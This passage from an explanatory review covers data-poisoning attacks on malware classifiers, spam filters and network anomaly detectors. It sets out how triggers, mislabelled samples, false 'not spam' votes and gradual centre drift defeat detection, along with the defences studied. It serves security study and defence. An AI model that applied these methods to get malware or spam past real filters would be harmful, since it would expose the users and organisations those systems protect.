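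None of the filters worked against the blended pattern, and the researchers conclude that it is much stealthier. But it was also much weaker under realistic limits. In these tests, the poisoned LightGBM model still caught 83.2 per cent of the malware that carried the blended pattern, and the neural network caught 84.6 per cent. Both models therefore missed about one marked file in six, compared with about half for the attacks that an isolation forest could remove. An attacker could add more poison to make up the difference, but would then have to place more files.

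### Protecting a single piece of malware

A backdoor that works for any malware is useful to an attacker but easier to discover by accident. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tried to protect one malicious file from detection. They added three sections to that file and to the harmless programs that most resembled it, then trained a classifier on the result.

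They repeated this for 23,400 malicious files from 234 malware families, again using EMBER. To reduce detection of the target to zero, they had to poison an average of 7.5 per cent of the training set for a neural network and 8.7 per cent for LightGBM, or roughly 45,000 to 52,000 files in a training set of 600,000. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases.

The paper's abstract says the attack reduces detection "from 99.23% to 0%", but in the body of the paper 99.23 per cent is the success rate of a test for a different attack, which hides a whole malware family. In that test, the defender keeps 20 known samples of each family and raises an alarm if a retrained model becomes much worse at recognising any family. The test almost never detected an attack on a single file, because the model still caught the other members of the family. A more sensitive version detected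 73 per cent of the attacks on LightGBM but raised false alarms in 70 per cent of clean cases. The researchers' most promising alternative, which flagged files on which the model was unusually uncertain, found 44 per cent of the marked malware with a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues also marked several real samples of the WannaCry ransomware, and a model with 8 per cent poison classified them as benign. They had checked beforehand that their models recognised the original samples, but they don't report giving the marked samples to a clean model. Some of the effect could therefore come from the added sections alone.

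*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, falls between the two designs. Its backdoor protects only one malware author's files. Yang and colleagues made it selective to avoid detection, having found that existing backdoors in malware classifiers were detectable. A defender who tries suspicious patterns on other malware has fewer chances to discover a trigger that works for only one author. They describe the attack as putting pieces of code from harmless Android apps into the malware while leaving its malicious behaviour intact.

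### When the attacker knows less

All these attackers knew a good deal about their victims. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), Suciu and colleagues proposed describing attackers by their knowledge and abilities. According to Shapira and colleagues, the paper's attack targeted one malicious Android app and also affected similar apps. Yang and colleagues conclude from this work that an attacker's success depends heavily on knowing which features the victim's model uses.

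In Severi and colleagues' experiments, the attack on LightGBM was only about 4 percentage points weaker when the attacker had a fifth of the training data. The attack also worked without knowledge of the model. A pattern designed on the neural network still cut LightGBM's detection of marked malware by about 82 points at a 1 per cent poison share. Both of these attackers could change any feature, however. An attacker who could change only the 17 realistic features, designed the pattern on a different model and had a fifth of the data reduced detection by only about 11 points at a 1 per cent poison share and 40 points at 4 per cent.

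Even that attacker knew the list of features, which the researchers name as a limitation. EMBER's list is public, but commercial vendors generally have no reason to publish theirs. Keeping the list secret gives only partial protection, because some features follow from the structure of Windows programs and are easy to guess.

### Mislabelled malware in a continuous feed

The experiments described so far poisoned a training set once and kept the labels correct. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) considers a company that keeps adding files from an outside feed, and compares poisoning with correct and incorrect labels. The attacker disguises real malware by adding material from harmless programs, hoping that the company's automated system will accept it as harmless.

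A malware classifier gives each file a score and flags the file as malware if the score is above a set threshold. Recall is the share of malware that it flags at that threshold. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

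| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 94.7% | 86.0% |
| False-positive rate | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Threshold | 0.597 | 0.794 |
| ROC AUC | 0.9922 | 0.9918 |

The poisoned files were malware with two small additions to the import table, which lists the outside functions a program uses. All of them were labelled "harmless", and they made up 2.85 per cent of the data, apparently the training set with these files included. Dolejš and colleagues report that performance stayed stable when the same kind of files were labelled correctly, but they give no figures for that case.

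The poisoned model's recall fell, but its AUC hardly changed, which means it still ranked malware above harmless files almost as well as before. Its effective decision threshold shifted, so among 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files, it would miss about 87 more pieces of malware and raise 23 fewer false alarms. Much of the damage may therefore be a calibration effect, which the company could repair by choosing a new threshold on data it trusts.

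The threshold plausibly rose because malware labelled as harmless was among the data used to set it. Dolejš and colleagues set the threshold to keep false positives low, with a target of 0.5 per cent. Mislabelled malware counts as a false positive whenever the model correctly gives it a high score, so the threshold would have to rise until most of these files fell below it. Lightly altered malware still looks like malware, so it would push the threshold up the most. This would also explain the otherwise odd result that heavier alterations did less harm even with more than twice as many poisoned files. With 6.73 per cent poison of the heaviest kind, recall was 93.1 per cent.

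The paper doesn't report recall at a fixed false-positive rate before and after poisoning, which would show whether the poisoning harmed detection. AUC averages over all thresholds, so an almost unchanged value doesn't rule out real damage at the low false-positive rates that antivirus companies care about.

The attacker's skill may also have contributed little. The attacker's practice model classified 32.6 per cent of the altered malware as harmless, but the two additions to the import table changed the classification from "malicious" to "harmless" for only 2.9 per cent. The model had evidently been missing about 30 per cent of the files before they were altered. If the attacker submitted the files that the practice model classified as harmless, as the paper's description of the attacker implies, most of the poisoned samples were ordinary malware that is hard to recognise, with the wrong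 label.

### A filter of several models

Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter that checks files before they enter the training set. Three LightGBM models classify each file, one by its byte distribution, one by its contents (such as text strings and library names) and one by its structure. The company accepts a file automatically only if all three models agree, and can send the rest to an analyst.

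The filter stopped 95.6 per cent of the poisoned files and kept 84.5 per cent of the clean ones. The structural model alone stopped 94.2 per cent of the poisoned files, while the other two models stopped 25.0 and 18.4 per cent. An attacker who learned to keep a file's structure looking normal would have to get past only the two weaker models.

The 95.6 per cent figure is for the most heavily altered files, which had eight additions of each kind and had reduced recall only slightly. For the lightly altered files that did the most damage, the paper says that the structural model detects changes to the import table well, but gives no combined rate. The filter also flags many clean files. Out of 100,000 clean files a day, 15,500 would need an analyst's review or be left out of training, and these would probably include many of the unusual new programs that retraining is meant to cover.

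The paper describes the work as preliminary. The attack used 12,500 files and poisoned the model once, although a real feed would give an attacker another chance to poison the model at every retraining.

### Poisoning a drift monitor along with the classifier

If a company retrains only on selected files, an attacker must also fool the system that selects them. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a drift monitor picks out the files that look least like the earlier training data, and analysts inspect these files before they go into the next training set. This gives the attacker two conflicting requirements, because the poisoned programs must look strange enough for the monitor to select them and the later malware must look ordinary enough to avoid inspection.

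One of the monitors, CADE, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild the original from it. Training pulls harmless files together in the compressed space and pushes malware away from them. For a new file, CADE measures the distance $d$ to the centre of each class and compares it with the typical distance $\tilde{d}$ of that class's training files:

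$$A = \frac{|d - \tilde{d}|}{b\,\tilde{d}}$$

The constant $b$ sets the scale. A file with a high $A$ for both classes counts as drifted.

This design explains why extra poison sometimes lowered the attacker's success. The autoencoder has to keep the poisoned programs distinct from one another to rebuild them, and there is limited room near the centre of the harmless class. As the number of poisoned programs grows, the autoencoder moves files with the trigger away from the centre, where the monitor detects them. In one test on Windows programs, the average distance of triggered files from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned programs increased from 100 to 1,000.

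A defender can't count on this, however. With a larger autoencoder, the distance in the same Windows test fell slightly, while on Android apps it increased with both sizes. The other monitor, Transcendent, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between harmless and malicious. A file far from the boundary on the harmless side counts as typical, even if it resembles no real program. Large alterations that CADE would have flagged could therefore get past Transcendent.

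### Modified malware in monthly active learning

In active learning, analysts label only the files the model is least certain about, and the model learns from those labels. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested what happens when an attacker's malware keeps entering this process. They used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, trained each detector on apps from 2021, and updated it with 400 newly labelled apps every month until the end of 2024.

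Their attacker had full knowledge of the model and added code from harmless apps to every piece of malware until the detector accepted it. The altered malware then replaced the original in the monthly learning. When analysts labelled one of these apps, they correctly marked it as malware. The table compares the results over the last 30 months. F1 ranges from 0 to 100, and "evasion" is the share of previously detected malware that the detector accepted after the attacker altered it.

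| Detector | F1 without an attacker | F1 with altered malware in the learning | Evasion if altered malware stays out of the learning | Evasion if it enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin, a linear model | 30.5 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| TIF, a neural network | 39.6 | 1.9 | 100% | 96.7% |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | 37.5 | 17.4 | 100% | 55.4% |
| DRMD, trained by reinforcement learning | 43.6 | 32.3 | 100% | 26.0% |
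| MalSets, the authors' design | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0% | 0% |

Herzog and colleagues present this as a study of evasion. F1 falls mainly because the altered malware gets past the detector, not because poisoned training data has damaged it. Training on the altered files made DeepDrebin and DRMD harder to fool, which agrees with the stable performance that Dolejš and colleagues report for correctly labelled malware.

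A more careful attacker kept altering each app until the detector's confidence was also high enough that the app was not sent to analysts for labelling. In some cases, this prevented the detector from learning from these apps. The evasion rate rose to 99.4 per cent against TIF but fell to 20.7 per cent against DRMD, so avoiding the analysts did not reliably help the attacker.

MalSets resists the attack because of a mathematical constraint. If $S$ is the set of features in an app and $o$ is anything the attacker adds, its score $f$ always satisfies

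$$f(S \cup o) \geq f(S)$$

The detector is constrained so that adding material to a program never lowers its malware score. It follows, though Herzog and colleagues do not say so, that a backdoor trigger made only of added features can't reduce the score of a piece of malware, however many harmless programs in the training set contain it. The constraint reduces accuracy somewhat, because the detector can't treat any feature as evidence of harmlessness. The same design without the constraint had an F1 of 48.1.

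This property, which Herzog and colleagues call monotonicity, also leaves the detector open to another attack. They warn that it "does not prevent data poisoning", and mention an attacker who adds malicious features to harmless apps. Correctly labelled as harmless, these apps would teach the detector that those features are weak signs of malware. Malware that depends on them could then score lower without being changed. Nobody has yet measured how many apps this would take.

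### Getting past several antivirus engines

The attacks on malware classifiers need either mislabelled malware or a large number of correctly labelled harmless files. Getting malware mislabelled is difficult because platforms combine the results of many antivirus engines. EMBER counts a file as malicious if at least 40 engines flag it. The dataset that Herzog and colleagues used requires only two, so an attacker must get malware past all but one of the engines to have it labelled harmless. Dolejš and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could do this. They assigned the wrong labels themselves and tried their disguises on a single practice model. The heaviest disguise fooled it about half of the time.

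New malware may briefly evade every antivirus engine, and a company that copies the engines' labels on the first day would then record it as harmless. Rescanning some weeks later would correct many of these labels but leave the training set less up to date. However, an attacker whose malware can evade nearly every engine already has most of what poisoning is supposed to provide. The added benefit of poisoning is that the model may keep missing later malware after the engines have caught up.

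Honest labels are much easier to get. Severi and colleagues ran their marked programs in a sandbox and scanned them with two antivirus engines, ESET and Norton, and no harmless program lost its label. A platform uses dozens of engines rather than two, but the attacker can tolerate losing some programs. If each of 60 engines had a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a marked program, independently of the others, about 3.7 per cent of the programs would collect two or more flags, and the attacker could replace them. Vendors that copy each other could make this worse for the attacker by turning one engine's mistaken flag into a malicious label, although such copying helped whoever sent crafted files to Microsoft in 2013.

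The number of files an attacker must supply is a bigger obstacle. Severi and colleagues put commercial training sets at tens to hundreds of millions of files. Poisoning one per cent of a set of 10 million would take 100,000 harmless programs, all different enough to survive the removal of near-duplicates, a step Dolejš and colleagues took when they assembled their own data. Shapira and colleagues, whose attack needs a larger share, estimate that it would take "a few million" files and suggest uploading them through a botnet. A classifier trained on a small, recent selection of files would be easier to poison, if the attacker could get files into that selection.

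Shapira and colleagues also propose a way for the attacker to avoid uploading programs. The attacker would contribute code containing the trigger to a popular open-source library, ideally as part of a fix for a security flaw. Other developers would then build the trigger into their own programs, and their users would upload those programs as they normally do. The attacker could no longer choose which programs carry the trigger. In a simulation on EMBER, the attack still worked with randomly chosen programs, but less well. The researchers did not test whether a library's maintainers would accept the code or whether the trigger would survive in the finished programs.

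## Spam filters and the "not spam" button

Spammers with webmail accounts can use the "not spam" button to label spam as legitimate. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly did this to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein wrote that attempts to shift a classifier's boundary in this way were the most common type of data poisoning Google observed.

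He called them attempts and did not say whether any changed what Gmail delivered, who was behind them or how many accounts they used. Gmail's filter combined a sender-reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other parts that he kept secret, so false reports could have affected one part without changing the final classification. The post is good evidence that spammers try to poison a major filter, but it doesn't show that they succeed.

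In a lawsuit filed in June 2010, Microsoft described a scheme that worked, at least for a while. The complaint, as summarised in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), alleged that Boris Mizhen and other defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* adds that they allegedly moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate then told Microsoft that the statistics showed people wanted the mail, and Microsoft unblocked it.

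These are Microsoft's allegations, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost. But Microsoft had little reason to invent the embarrassing claim that the associate deceived it. If the complaint is right, the false votes did some of their damage without retraining anything, because someone at Microsoft believed them.

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011, *Spam or ham?*) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" from hacked accounts. This "vote gaming", as the researchers call it, let spammers keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer. The researchers identified 1.1 million accounts that might have taken part.

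### Deciding whose votes count

Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. A provider can limit how many reports it learns from per user, or give each further report from the same user less weight. This would stop a spammer with a few hundred mailboxes but do little against the scheme Microsoft alleged, in which two million accounts made 200,000 reports a day. That is an average of one report per account every ten days, and many honest users report more often. A limit per internet address also affects everyone who shares a connection, such as students in a university residence.

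Ramachandran and colleagues instead used clustering to find groups of accounts that behave alike. They report a false-positive rate of 0.17 per cent. If that is a share of honest accounts, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly suspect 170,000 people. Ignoring those people's votes would barely affect them, but locking their mailboxes would be a serious mistake.

Filters can also give more weight to users who have been right before. Prakash and O'Donnell (2005), in *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems*, describe how their company, Cloudmark, did this. A user's software sends a short fingerprint of a message with the user's verdict, and the fingerprint enters the list of known spam only after several trusted users agree. According to Cloudmark's *A Reputation-Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, a user's reputation depends on how often the wider community agrees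 with them. A new account therefore has little influence, and one that keeps vouching for spam should lose its influence. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2008), in *Trusting spam reporters*, proposed a similar system to run alongside existing filters.

This has drawbacks for honest users. The first recipients of a new spam message have to read and report it before the system protects anyone else. Newcomers' reports count for little. A person who wants a newsletter that most recipients consider junk may lose reputation for voting truthfully. Honest votes are also noisy. In a 2009 discussion among network operators, *Yahoo and their mail filters*, one participant said they had seen people mark email from close relatives as spam.

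Reputation is probably weakest against the hacked accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues found, because a hacked account keeps its owner's good record. The attacker may not need to outvote honest users, because Cloudmark's system stops relying on a fingerprint when users disagree about whether the matching message is spam. This protects legitimate mail, but enough trusted "not spam" votes could also keep a spam message in circulation.

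### How SpamBayes scores a message

To study how labels change a filter, researchers have mostly used open-source filters they could retrain themselves. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) chose SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attacker could only send email, and the victim correctly labelled all of it as spam, so the attack used no false labels.

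SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score based on how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

$N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set ("ham" is the usual name for legitimate mail), and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers that contain the word. A word found only in spam scores 1, and a word found only in legitimate mail scores 0. Since a few sightings prove little, the filter then pulls the score towards a starting value $x$:

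$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P_S(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

Here $N(w)$ is the total number of training messages with the word, and $s$ sets how strongly the filter holds on to $x$.

Suppose a builder's mailbox contains 1,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, and the word "scaffolding" occurs in five of the legitimate ones. An attacker sends 20 spam messages that contain the word, or 1 per cent of the new training set. With $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the score changes as follows:

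| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam with "scaffolding" | 0 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,020 |
| Legitimate mail with "scaffolding" | 5 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 |
| $P_S(w)$ | 0 | 0.80 |
| $f(w)$ | 0.08 | 0.79 |

The word has gone from good evidence of legitimate mail to fairly good evidence of spam. A common word's score is harder to change. If "meeting" occurs in 100 legitimate messages and five spam messages, the same 20 attack messages raise its score only from 0.05 to 0.20. But the words that identify a particular customer or project tend to be rare, so a few attack messages can change their scores a lot.

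To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words with the most extreme scores, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines the rest:

$$I = \frac{1 + H - S}{2}$$

$H$ is close to 1 when the words look like spam, and $S$ is close to 1 when they look legitimate. By default, the filter labels a message legitimate if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. When a message has strong evidence of both kinds, $H$ and $S$ are both close to 0 and $I$ is about 0.5. A partly successful attack can therefore leave legitimate mail in the "unsure" category, which Nelson and colleagues consider nearly as bad for the user as labeling it spam.

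### A dictionary sent as spam

In the dictionary attack, the attacker doesn't know what the victim's mail is about, so the attack message includes as many words as possible. One version contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another contained the 90,000 most common words, including slang and frequent misspellings, from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups.

Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection built around the email of the energy company Enron. After they added 101 Usenet messages, 1 per cent of the training set, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The attack hardly affected how the filter classified spam. A spammer could still benefit, because a user who keeps losing legitimate mail may turn the filter off or start reading through the spam folder.

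The 1 per cent is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2 per cent of messages, the Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or roughly 86 per cent of the text in the training set. A provider that checked message size would have noticed the attack.

Justin Mason had co-written a 2004 report on a similar attack. Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that, in that work, common English words in spam lowered a filter's precision (the share of messages it called spam that really were spam) from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another. When the SpamBayes paper came out, Mason told the filter's mailing list in *interesting paper* (2008) that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since his report. He suggested limiting how many words the filter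 learns from each message. This would take little effort, but the filter would learn less from long legitimate messages, and the attacker could split the dictionary across smaller emails.

Nelson and colleagues tested a more direct defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each new message, the defender trains one small filter with it and one without it, then compares their errors on other mail. The researchers trained on 20 messages, tested on 50, and repeated the comparison five times. RONI caught all the dictionary messages and wrongly flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary message made the small filter correctly classify at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average, while the most damaging ordinary spam message reduced that number by 4.4.

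That gap is fairly narrow for such a small test. The method also needs tiny training sets, because one message among millions would have no measurable effect. A large provider would have to run the comparison for a huge number of messages. Nelson and colleagues drew the test messages from the same pool as the training data, and that pool could already be poisoned, so a provider would do better with a test set that somebody had checked. Honest users with unusual mail might also lose out if the filter refused to learn from messages that made it slightly worse for everybody else.

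Their other defence reset the two cut-offs after each training run, using half of the training data to choose them. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it put nearly all the spam in the "unsure" category, even when the attack messages were only 1 per cent of the training set. Users would have had to sort the spam by hand, which is close to what the attacker wanted.

### Blocking one expected message

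The focused attack targets a single message that the victim has not yet received. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. After the filter has learned from this spam, the bid looks like spam to the filter too.

The researchers tried this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, with a mailbox of 5,000 messages for training. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target, the filter changed its classification of 60 per cent of the targets. With 100 emails and half the words, it misclassified the target 32 per cent of the time. The paper describes the 300 emails as 16 per cent of the original training set, but 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000.

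RONI did not detect these messages. They make the filter misclassify a future email but barely change how it classifies the mail the defender already has, so a test on existing mail shows almost none of the damage. A carefully checked test set would also miss them unless it happened to contain an email like the competitor's bid.

Some messages are easy to predict because they follow a public template. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz (2017) used words from the standard emails of Helios, an online voting system, to poison Bogofilter, another open-source spam filter. They report that the attack could easily suppress genuine Helios emails. A voter who never sees the invitation may not realise that there is an election, and the organisers may see only a low turnout.

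Jonker and colleagues tested the filter outside a working mail system, and in one version they assumed that the victim marked every attack message as spam. Real users are less diligent, but Bogofilter can also train itself on its own classifications, in which case the victim doesn't have to click anything.

### False votes and good words compared

False "not spam" votes raise $N_H(w)$, the count for each word $w$ in legitimate mail, so the filter lets through spam that contains those words. Attackers can also send spam full of ordinary words, which raises the words' spam counts, $N_S(w)$, and makes the filter block legitimate mail that uses them.

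In the 2,000-message mailbox from the earlier example, suppose "casino" occurs in 200 spam messages and no legitimate ones. Twenty false votes for messages containing the word lower its score from nearly 1 to 0.91. The attacker would need 250 to lower it to 0.5, because the filter has already seen the word in so much correctly labelled spam. This may be partly why the Gmail attackers sent so many reports. A web address that the filter has never seen would score 0.02 after only 20 false votes, so a spammer would gain the most by voting before a campaign starts. Gmail's filter is far more complicated than this, but any filter that learns from votes has less evidence when a sender is new.

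To cast false "not spam" votes, a spammer needs accounts with the provider, but benefits directly because more advertisements reach inboxes. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends word-stuffed spam and needs only the victim's address and an honest "spam" label. However, the attacker gains nothing from blocking good mail unless the victim gives up on the filter or the lost message was valuable. That difference may explain why providers have caught spammers casting false votes, while Mason had seen no sign of the dictionary attack by 2008.

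Correctly labelled spam can also help other spam get through, though very inefficiently. Graham-Cumming sent a filter spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. Each message raised the filter's spam total but not its count for any word found in real spam, so those words gradually looked less typical of spam. After 341,700 of these messages, about 34 for every real message in the test, the filter caught just under 97 per cent of spam, down from 99.80 per cent. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical and noted that the filter's owner could defeat it by deleting rarely seen words, though this would also delete the names of a user's less frequent correspondents.

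A provider can look for both kinds of damage before it releases a retrained filter. Bursztein suggests running the new filter silently on live mail and comparing its verdicts with the old filter's. He also suggests requiring it to pass a test on a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content. A filter that had started to misclassify a third of legitimate mail would fail these checks immediately. False votes for a single new sender, or a focused attack on one company's bid, would change only a few verdicts among millions. The provider has to decide how much difference is too much, because a retrained filter is supposed to disagree with the old one about new kinds of spam. While its engineers investigate, users keep the old filter and receive whatever spam it misses.

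## Slow drift in network and industrial anomaly detectors

Unlike a spammer trying to mislead a mail filter, an attacker who targets an anomaly detector usually doesn't need anyone to label data, because activity that raises no alarm counts as normal when the operator retrains the model. Each time the attacker stays just inside the limit, the next version of the model accepts activity slightly beyond the old limit. After enough updates, the detector may accept an attack it would have flagged at the start. A face lock that updates its stored template can drift in the same way.

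### The cost of moving a centre

One of the simplest anomaly detectors turns each item, such as a web request, into a point in a space with one axis per feature. It stores the average of $n$ normal points, called the centre $c$, and flags any new point that lies more than a fixed distance $r$ from it. When the detector accepts a new point $x$, the centre moves to

$$c + \frac{x - c}{n+1}$$

The attacker wants to drag the centre towards the planned attack. The most useful point lies exactly $r$ away in that direction, since the detector would flag and discard anything further out. The first such point moves the centre by $r/(n+1)$ and the second by $r/(n+2)$, because the centre is by then an average of more points. After $i$ points, the centre has moved

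$$d = r\left(\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i}\right) \approx r \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

so the attacker needs about $n(e^{d/r} - 1)$ points.

This applies if the whole history counts equally. Many detectors gradually forget old data so that they can follow changes. If every new point has a fixed weight of $1/n$, each injected point moves the centre by $r/n$, and the attacker needs only $n \cdot d/r$ points. With $n = 1{,}000$, the two rules compare as follows:

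| Distance the centre must move | Points needed if all history counts | Points needed with a fixed weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.18r$ | about 200 | 180 |
| $r$ | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| $3r$ | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| $5r$ | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

The centre only has to come within $r$ of the attack, so an attack $4r$ from the original centre requires a movement of $3r$.

A long memory makes attacks far from the detector's centre very difficult but hardly affects those close to it. It also makes the detector slow to adapt, since a centre that already averages a million points barely moves when traffic really changes.

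Kloft and Laskov (2012) prove both results in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Nelson and Joseph (2006) had found that the effort an attack requires grows exponentially when the detector keeps all past data. Kloft and Laskov consider that result too optimistic to be of much use, because a detector that never discards data can't serve the purpose of online learning. They also tested a rule that discards the stored point most similar to the new one. In their simulations, the attacker's progress was still linear, and with many features it was slightly faster than under the fixed-weight rule.

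Other kinds of anomaly detector take different numbers of poisoned samples to defeat. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates the minimum number an attacker would need against three of them and checks the estimates on standard test datasets. One is DBSCAN, which groups points that lie in dense regions. Suppose a point counts as dense if at least ten points lie within a distance $\varepsilon$, and the planned attack lies $3\varepsilon$ beyond the edge of the normal group. Two clumps of ten points, placed $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ from the edge, would connect the attack to the group. More honest data offers no protection here, because the attacker needs about 20 points whether the detector has stored a thousand honest points or a million.

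### How honest traffic limits the drift

The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that no legitimate data arrive between the attacker's points and that the attacker always knows where the centre is. Kloft and Laskov drop the first assumption but keep the second, because an intruder who can watch the same traffic can build nearly the same model.

Suppose the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the new points, and each point has a weight of $1/n$. An attack point pushes the centre outward by $r/n$. An honest point pulls it back, on average by $d/n$, where $d$ is the distance the centre has already moved. The expected movement per point is therefore

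$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\nu r - (1-\nu)d\right]$$

This falls to zero when

$$d = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\, r$$

and on average the centre never gets further than that, however long the attacker continues. With 5 per cent of the traffic, the limit is $0.053r$. With half of it, the limit is $r$, and to move the centre by $3r$ the attacker would need three quarters of all traffic. In the example with $n = 1{,}000$, 3,000 attack points moved the centre by $3r$ when nothing else arrived. Mixed with 3,000 honest points, they would move it by about $0.95r$.

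The limit holds only if honest traffic stays centred where it was and the detector keeps accepting all of it. As the centre moves, honest points on the far side may start to raise alarms and drop out of the training data. The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises and the drift speeds up. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false-positive rate and stop updating the model if the rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$. The centre's expected movement then can't exceed

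$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}\, r$$

With $\nu$ at 5 per cent and $\alpha$ at 0.5 per cent, this is $0.058r$, only a little more than before.

They suggest measuring the false-positive rate in practice by holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before the model learns from it. But somebody has to decide which alarms were false, so the operator needs some of the labels that an anomaly detector was supposed to do without. An attacker might also cause false alarms to stop the updates, which would leave the detector with an increasingly outdated model.

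Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on web requests recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute. Their attacks used 20 exploits from Metasploit, a security testing toolkit. When the attacker controlled all the new traffic and the detector stored 250 points, replacing between 2 and 35 per cent of those points was enough to get an exploit accepted.

The attack took little effort because the exploits lay close to normal traffic. In a larger test with 1,000 stored points, they were only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary. At that distance, a detector that kept every past data point would hardly have done better, as the first row of the table shows. Exploits so close to the boundary might also be easy to disguise as normal traffic, in which case the attacker wouldn't need to poison the detector.

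Legitimate traffic made the attack considerably harder. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need to send between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of all requests, depending on the exploit, and simulations agreed well with this. For the exploit with the predicted threshold of 15.2 per cent, an attacker sending 16 per cent of the traffic succeeded and one sending 14 per cent failed.

Such a share is more realistic on a site with less traffic. If a website receives a million honest requests a day, the attacker would have to add roughly 58,000 to 179,000. On a site with 10,000 requests a day, the attacker would need only 580 to 1,790, which a single computer can easily send. A small organisation that copies a busy site's detector settings therefore gets much less protection from them.

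Another defence divides the training data into time slices, trains a small model on each, and rejects new data that any of these models classifies as abnormal. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker who knows the small models can choose points that all of them accept. The attacker could still move the centre, but not as far at each step.

### Extra traffic on a backbone network

A centre and a radius describe traffic rather crudely. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector that looks for unusual combinations of traffic across a whole network. They used data from Abilene, a US backbone network, where the detector tracked traffic volume on 54 links. One week of five-minute averages gave 2,016 measurements per link.

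Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, because the same data cross several links on the way to their destination. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few directions in which the measurements vary most. Together these directions form the "normal subspace". If $y$ is the list of 54 volumes at one moment, after subtracting their averages, and the columns of $P$ are the normal directions, the detector calculates the part that normal variation doesn't explain:

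$$y_{\text{residual}} = y - PP^{T}y$$

A large residual raises an alarm. The intended use was to detect denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a target with traffic.

PCA treats the directions in which traffic varies most as normal, so an attacker can distort the model by adding variation. Before the real attack, they send extra traffic, called chaff, in irregular amounts along the route that the flood will take. When PCA is fitted to this traffic, the normal subspace turns towards the flood's direction. Suppose a flood produces a deviation of 100 units, all of it outside the clean model's normal subspace, and the alarm threshold is 60. If chaff has turned the subspace to within 30 degrees of the flood's direction, the same flood leaves a residual of $100 \times \sin 30° = 50$, and no alarm sounds.

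Five members of the same team report the results in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which is unrelated to the NIST taxonomy of that name. On clean data, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of the denial-of-service attacks. After one week of chaff that raised average traffic by 10 per cent, it missed 28 per cent. In an earlier version of the experiment, 4 per cent extra traffic doubled the share of missed attacks.

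The attacker in the 28 per cent case could see current traffic only on the link where they added chaff. The researchers also tested an attacker who added chaff at random and one who knew all future traffic on every link. No real attacker could know that much, but the test helped show how far the method could go. None of the attackers could delete traffic or falsify the network's own measurements.

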